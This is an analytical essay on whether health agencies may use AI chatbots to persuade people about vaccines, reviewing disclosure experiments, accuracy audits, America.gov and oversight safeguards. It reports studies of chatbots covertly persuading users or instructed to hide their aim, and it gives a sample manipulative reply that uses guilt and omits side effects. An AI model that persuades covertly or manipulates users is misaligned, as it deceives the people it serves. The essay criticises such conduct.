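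Protecting other people is a third justification. A person who refuses the measles vaccine can infect babies who are too young to receive it. The strength of this justification depends on how well the vaccine limits spread, so evidence that it prevents illness in the recipient is not enough. The HPV vaccine protects future sexual partners as well as the vaccinated child, though mostly years later.

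None of these reasons justifies deceiving people. Brown expects some to argue that in an emergency an agency should use whatever works best. Oxman and colleagues accept persuasion in emergencies even when important uncertainties remain, but want authorities to acknowledge those uncertainties. If an agency plays down possible side effects that later turn out to be real, people may refuse the next vaccine too.

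### Whether openness spoils the effect

A more practical objection is that a chatbot stops working once people know it is an AI meant to persuade them. The experiments suggest that disclosing that it is an AI does not make it less persuasive, but disclosing its aim sometimes does.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (*PNAS Nexus*) reports the experiment with 955 people that Boissin led. The researchers told participants that they would talk to either an AI or an expert, but GPT-4o argued against the participant's belief in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points on average, and belief in other unsupported ideas, such as unconventional theories about disease, fell by about 6. The label made no significant difference. An agency therefore seems to gain nothing by passing off its chatbot as a doctor, although the deception only partly worked,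 since only 45% of the "expert" group described their partner as human. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports a similar result for written messages in a study of over 1,500 Americans.

Disclosing the aim had a larger effect in politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions and were told that it was trying to change their opinion. This group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against the campaign. But the notice also showed that the chatbot had been instructed to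 hide its aim, an instruction an honest agency would not give, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning this from the effect of learning the aim itself.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. That kind of notice made no difference in this experiment, so an agency that only follows the rule would still leave people unaware of its purpose.

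Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, also found that openness weakened persuasion. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a warning that LLMs can be told to persuade and may present evidence selectively cut attitude change by about 48%. They caution that factual beliefs may respond differently. *Just the facts* supports this, because disclosing the AI's goal did not substantially weaken debunking. Openness would therefore probably make a vaccine chatbot only slightly less persuasive when it corrects a false claim, but weaken it more when it urges someone to get vaccinated. Nobody appears to have tested this with a vaccine chatbot.

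Covert persuasion may not achieve much anyway. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

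This result shows that a chatbot can persuade people without hiding its purpose. It does not prove that openness makes arguments more persuasive, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the topic arose, so its users may have read far fewer arguments. Hidden persuasion can also work, as the experiment on moral values suggests.

An agency has no right to any part of a chatbot's effect that disappears when people learn its aim, because that part depended on their not knowing. But warning people may also lead them to discount true statements along with slanted ones. A chatbot that is only as persuasive as a leaflet without the warning could then be less persuasive with it. People who know the aim may also never start the conversation, which these experiments could not measure because participants were paid or required to take part.

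### One question and three replies

Suppose the mother of a 12-year-old girl asks an agency's chatbot about the side effects of the HPV vaccine. The chatbot could reply in at least three ways.

- **Informing:** "The common ones are a sore arm, a headache and a mild fever. Some teenagers faint after the injection, so clinics may ask them to sit for 15 minutes. Severe allergic reactions are very rare, and clinics can treat them. The vaccine prevents most cervical cancers, and the health department recommends it. A nurse can discuss your daughter's medical history with you."
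- **Openly arguing:** "This is the health department's chatbot, and its purpose is to encourage HPV vaccination." It then lists the same side effects and continues: "The department believes the protection is well worth these risks, because they are short-lived or treatable and cervical cancer can kill. What worries you most?"
- **Manipulating:** "I can hear how much you love her. Most girls get nothing worse than a sore arm. Could you forgive yourself if she got cancer because of what you decide today?"

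The manipulative reply would pass a claim-by-claim fact-check because its only medical claim is true. But it doesn't mention fainting or allergic reactions, and it uses a fake personal connection and guilt instead of evidence.

The other two replies are similar because the evidence for this vaccine is strong. They would differ if the mother said she would rather wait a few years. A chatbot that informs would explain that the vaccine works best before exposure to the virus, and stop. A chatbot that argues would use the same fact as a reason to book now. That is acceptable if it has stated its aim, but if it kept arguing after she clearly refused, it would be pressuring her. This concern is realistic because one simulated HPV chatbot in Passanante's review had a protocol for pursuing the recommendation when a parent resisted or disengaged.

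### Conditions for a permissible chatbot

An agency could meet most of these objections if its chatbot satisfied six conditions.

1. **It states its aim and sponsor.** The first message should name the agency, make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and explain what the agency hopes to achieve. The agency should also publish the chatbot's instructions, so that outsiders can check whether the stated aim is the real one.
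2. **It gives the real risks.** Users should learn about serious side effects without having to ask, and see benefits and harms as numbers out of the same total, such as per 10,000 children. The chatbot should also say what remains uncertain.
3. **It argues only when the evidence is clear.** Oxman and colleagues suggest that most well-informed people should agree with an agency's reasons for persuading. If a vaccine does not pass that test for a particular group, the chatbot should only inform them.
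4. **People can leave freely.** It should stop arguing when someone declines, and nobody should have to talk to it to get an appointment or any other service.
5. **A human is available.** A nurse or doctor can consider the medical history that the chatbot lacks. People who see no point in arguing with an AI also need someone who can take their objections seriously.
6. **The agency limits its use of the data.** People may reveal illnesses, fears and family conflicts in these conversations. The agency should use what they write to answer them and to check the chatbot for errors, then delete it. It should not build profiles for later persuasion or pass the conversations to employers, insurers or the police.

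## Who controls the chatbot and whether people trust it

A health agency could meet all six conditions when it launches a chatbot and stop meeting them after the next election. Whoever runs the agency can change the chatbot's instructions and rewrite the official pages it draws on, and users would be unlikely to notice. Even a chatbot that stays accurate will achieve little if its intended users distrust the agency.

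### What agencies have run so far

Most chatbots that health bodies have offered the public answer questions and don't try to persuade. One of the best known is VIRA, the Vaccine Information Resource Assistant, which IBM and the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health released in 2021 for young Americans with questions about COVID-19 vaccines. Joi describes how its makers trained it through discussions with front-line health workers, and how scientists adjusted its replies after seeing what people asked. Its tone was chatty, and it added "Pinky swear!" when it told someone that the vaccines could not alter DNA.

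IBM researchers later released more than 8,000 conversations between VIRA and the public. But according to Passanante's review, no randomized trial had tested by August 2022 whether VIRA changed anyone's mind.

The World Health Organization's tools have also only provided information. In March 2020 it opened a WhatsApp service that sent prepared answers about COVID-19. In April 2024 it released S.A.R.A.H., an LLM with an animated face that gives tips on diet, stress and quitting smoking in eight languages. MIT Technology Review reported that S.A.R.A.H. had invented the names and addresses of clinics in San Francisco. That kind of error would do more harm in a tool that tells parents where to have a child vaccinated.

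The technology company Twilio built a chatbot that other organisations could adapt, and Save the Children made a version for Indonesia. Twilio supplied two templates, one trained on the American Medical Association's answers to common questions and the other on answers from India's health ministry. Both used the same software, so what users read depended largely on the choice of source.

### How accurate the answers are

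An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 makes chatbots look too unreliable for this work. Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek questions on five topics prone to misinformation, including vaccines and cancer. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). A study published in the *Lancet* in January tested whether chatbots accept made-up claims. The most reliable chatbot treated more than 10% of the claims as true, and the least reliable treated more than half as true (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

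These results describe older models. The *BMJ Open* answers date from February 2025, and companies have since updated many of the models in the Lancet study. In October 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine. Ross describes the test in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (2026), and *ChatGPT on Vaccines, Measles, and Autism* (Autism Policy and Politics, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the answers were accurate and "pushed back on misinformation without being dismissive". This informal test covered one product and one vaccine, so it can't provide an error rate.

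The model's age is also only part of the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo was already old when researchers used it in the American HPV trial, yet an automated check found only 0.4% of its claims inaccurate. In that trial, the model discussed a single well-documented vaccine. The *BMJ Open* questions were chosen because they attract misinformation, and the experts judged whole answers, so one bad claim could lower the rating of an entire answer.

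Even if only 0.4% of claims are wrong, about one conversation in 25 will include an error, assuming that a typical conversation contains ten factual claims and errors fall at random. An agency with 100,000 conversations a year would then give about 4,000 people inaccurate information, though most of the errors might be trivial.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found many inaccuracies when it asked AI tools about technical or fast-changing matters. One of its test questions was how to catch up a six-year-old who had received only one dose of pneumococcal vaccine. Parents ask such questions, and the recommended schedule in the United States changed during 2026. An agency would do better to send these questions to a nurse than to let an LLM work out a schedule.

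Users can also get poor results from a chatbot that is accurate when given complete information. PBS describes an Oxford University study in which chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time from a complete written description. But when about 1,300 people used chatbots to research hypothetical conditions, they made no better decisions than people who searched online or relied on their own judgment. An agency therefore has to test its chatbot with ordinary parents, who leave things out and misread replies, as well as with well-formed questions.

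### Trust in agencies and in AI

Many Americans already ask chatbots about their health. A survey by KFF, a health research group, found that one third turn to them for medical guidance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The West Health-Gallup Center surveyed about 5,600 people and found that one in four do. The surveys probably asked different questions, but either figure means an agency's chatbot would compete with ones people already use.

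Trust in the agencies has fallen. In a September 2025 KFF poll, only half of American adults trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines. Trust in Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, was lower still. KFF Health News cites a poll by The Economist and YouGov in which just over a quarter of respondents trusted his medical advice "a lot" or "somewhat".

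An AI label may also reduce goodwill toward an agency. In *Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak and colleagues, 2023), people rated vaccination messages written by GPT-3, an early LLM, as more effective than messages written by the CDC, but disliked messages that carried an AI label. The researchers concluded that people want health messages to come from human institutions. This dislike is compatible with Boissin's finding that an AI label did not weaken debunking, since someone can dislike a source and still find its evidence convincing. But it could keep people from starting a conversation with a chatbot.

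Health communicators also worry about backlash, where trying to persuade people can harden their views. Karin Tamerius, who helped develop a vaccine chatbot that listens to concerns and makes suggestions, told Joi that giving advice "triggers a desire to resist". The vaccine trials give this fear little support, though they could not show how people who avoid taking part in research would react.

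Backlash against AI itself may be a bigger risk, because the people an agency wants to reach could easily refuse to use its chatbot. Many people in Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement doubt vaccines, and part of the movement also opposes the AI industry. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, reports that Moms Across America, a prominent MAHA group, campaigns against data centers. Fortune (2025) found similar unease in the movement about AI tools that analyze health data.

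A second fear is that chatbots will replace human contact. Defend Public Health's *RFK Jr. Wants You to See A Chatbot Not Your Doctor* (2026), a commentary from an advocacy group, argues that patients want someone who knows them and can help them through the health system. There is some evidence of replacement. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* (2026) cites West Health-Gallup figures showing that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a provider because of a chatbot's advice. But those figures cover every kind of health question and mostly commercial chatbots. In the Chinese HPV trial, by contrast, parents with the chatbot were more than twice as likely to consult a professional as those without it. The design probably matters a good deal, because a chatbot can end a conversation with a clinic's phone number or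 an invitation to keep chatting.

One public error could also discredit a whole agency. RealFood.gov, a federal nutrition website, offered a chatbot based on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. Users got it to recommend foods to insert into the rectum, and Ynetnews' *White House embarrassment* reports that the chatbot also cited fake studies. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* adds that the site dropped Grok's name from its invitation to users after journalists asked about the arrangement. The risk to trust is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether this embarrassment lowered trust in the department's other advice.

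### America.gov

The US government launched a much larger chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, and is advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". For now it mainly answers questions, but the next version, due in early 2027, is supposed to let people complete forms and applications.

That same day, Kennedy told a MAHA summit that AI would "free us from medical tyranny" and give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, then asked the new service, America.gov, 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. She points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs, including the CDC. According to Defend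 Public Health, Paul Offit, a pediatrician and vaccine expert, concluded that the site gives false and biased information about vaccines.

Other journalists found that it would contradict the president. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) reports that America.gov rejected Donald Trump's claim that the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. It answered that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians, and that combination vaccines mean fewer injections than the number of diseases covered.

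Its answers to political questions were less consistent. On launch day, it said official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. Asked the same question a day later, it said it did not provide political commentary, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted Trump on inflation. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (2026), Legum and Lotz recorded further changes over the two days.

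| Time | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come way down? | No, citing official price data |
| 29 September, afternoon | The same | Refused |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered again |
| 30 September, around 9:15 a.m. | Who won the 2020 election? | Refused one journalist, though a colleague in Arkansas got "Biden" |
| 30 September, late afternoon | The same | Biden |

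Legum blamed the administration for the refusals. A deliberate change is possible, but it would not easily explain why two colleagues got different answers to the same question. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that when a question is close to what a model treats as too political, the model may by chance answer it one time and refuse it the next. The two underlying models might also behave differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the chatbot's hidden rules might also be steering it toward the president's views.

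Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because the government had not published those rules. The agency responsible did not immediately answer questions about them, and the chatbot did not reveal its instructions when asked. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The same uncertainty would be worse for a vaccine chatbot, because parents who see an answer about side effects disappear overnight may well assume the government is hiding something.

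The instructions are only one way to change what such a chatbot tells people. A chatbot confined to official sources typically finds government pages related to the question, then uses an LLM to write an answer based on them. Officials can therefore change its answers by editing those pages, without changing the chatbot itself.

The CDC has already made an edit of this kind. Its website used to state that vaccines do not cause autism, which the research supports. In November 2025 the agency changed the page to say that this is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies have not ruled out a link (quoted in a formal complaint by the immunology researcher Larson, 2025). Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy that the original statement would stay on the site, according to The Atlanta Voice. In August 2026 Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination, blaming the shots for a rise in autism.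 *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link.

Suppose a parent had asked a chatbot like America.gov in early 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, and asked again a year later. Even if the model and its instructions were the same both times, the first answer would be a plain no, and the second might be that nobody can be sure.

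This is a problem because restricting a chatbot to official sources is a standard way to prevent errors. The restriction made sense when those sources were reliable. An earlier study summarised by The Communication Initiative found that the CDC's vaccination answers and ChatGPT's were both mostly accurate. On autism, a general-purpose chatbot may now be safer than one restricted to official sources, because it draws on the wider medical literature. "What you're actually getting is medical expertise," the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel told Perrone. A spokesperson for Kennedy's department replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology, and that the aim was to help people question their health data and make decisions with their doctors.

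The "72 jabs" answer shows that official sources do not all change at once. A government's statistics, reports and older guidance can contradict its current leaders, and a chatbot that searches them all may find the contradiction. That protection lasts only while the documents stay online and the chatbot keeps searching them.

### Safeguards against a change of control

The most direct protection is to have an organization outside the national government host the chatbot. The journalist Karen Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many US pediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC, and that some are already writing their own guidance. A state health department or a pediatricians' association could base a chatbot on such material. The chatbot would also benefit from people's trust in their own doctors,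 which in KFF's polls is well above their trust in government agencies.

This moves the problem of control but doesn't solve it. State governments change hands too, and parents in neighbouring states could get conflicting answers. Critics will point to a medical association's professional interests. Individual clinicians can also host chatbots, but may accept little responsibility for them. Gounder, for instance, offers her own AI chatbots under terms that disclaim liability for decisions people make after using them. (This means that when she reviewed America.gov, she was reviewing a possible competitor.) A public agency should not be able to disclaim responsibility this way.

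Publishing the chatbot's instructions would have helped settle the argument over America.gov's refusals, if the government had also kept a dated record of every change. But the instructions would not reveal an edit to the CDC's autism page, because an instruction to "use official sources" would stay the same when the page changed. The agency would also need to publish its list of sources, keep old versions of each page, and announce when it switches models. These steps require few resources, but they rely on the agency to keep the record honestly and on someone else to read it.

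Outside auditors test what users see, so they can catch problems from any of these causes. They need to ask many questions to estimate the error rate precisely. If an auditor asks 40 randomly chosen questions and finds four wrong answers, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 24%. With 400 questions and 40 wrong answers, the range narrows to roughly 7% to 13%.

Auditors must also repeat each question. If a chatbot refuses a borderline question 30% of the time by chance, one refusal is weak evidence of a new rule, but ten refusals in a row would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of ten attempts. On a site like America.gov, the auditor would have to wait more than two hours between attempts, because otherwise the ten refusals might be one stored answer shown ten times.

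The standard the auditor uses matters most. An auditor who checks answers against the CDC's website would pass a chatbot that repeats the CDC's errors. The standard should therefore come from several independent bodies, such as medical associations and other countries' health agencies, and should separate the questions they agree on from those they don't. The auditor also needs the right to publish findings without the agency's permission.

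KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes new rules that have begun to address human oversight and accountability. Human oversight prevents many ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't protect against an overseeing official who wants the chatbot's answer changed. To address that risk, an agency's contract with the host could require the chatbot to stop discussing a vaccine whenever an audit finds a serious error, and to refer people to a clinician until the auditor confirms the correction. A future government could still cancel the contract, but it would have to do so publicly.
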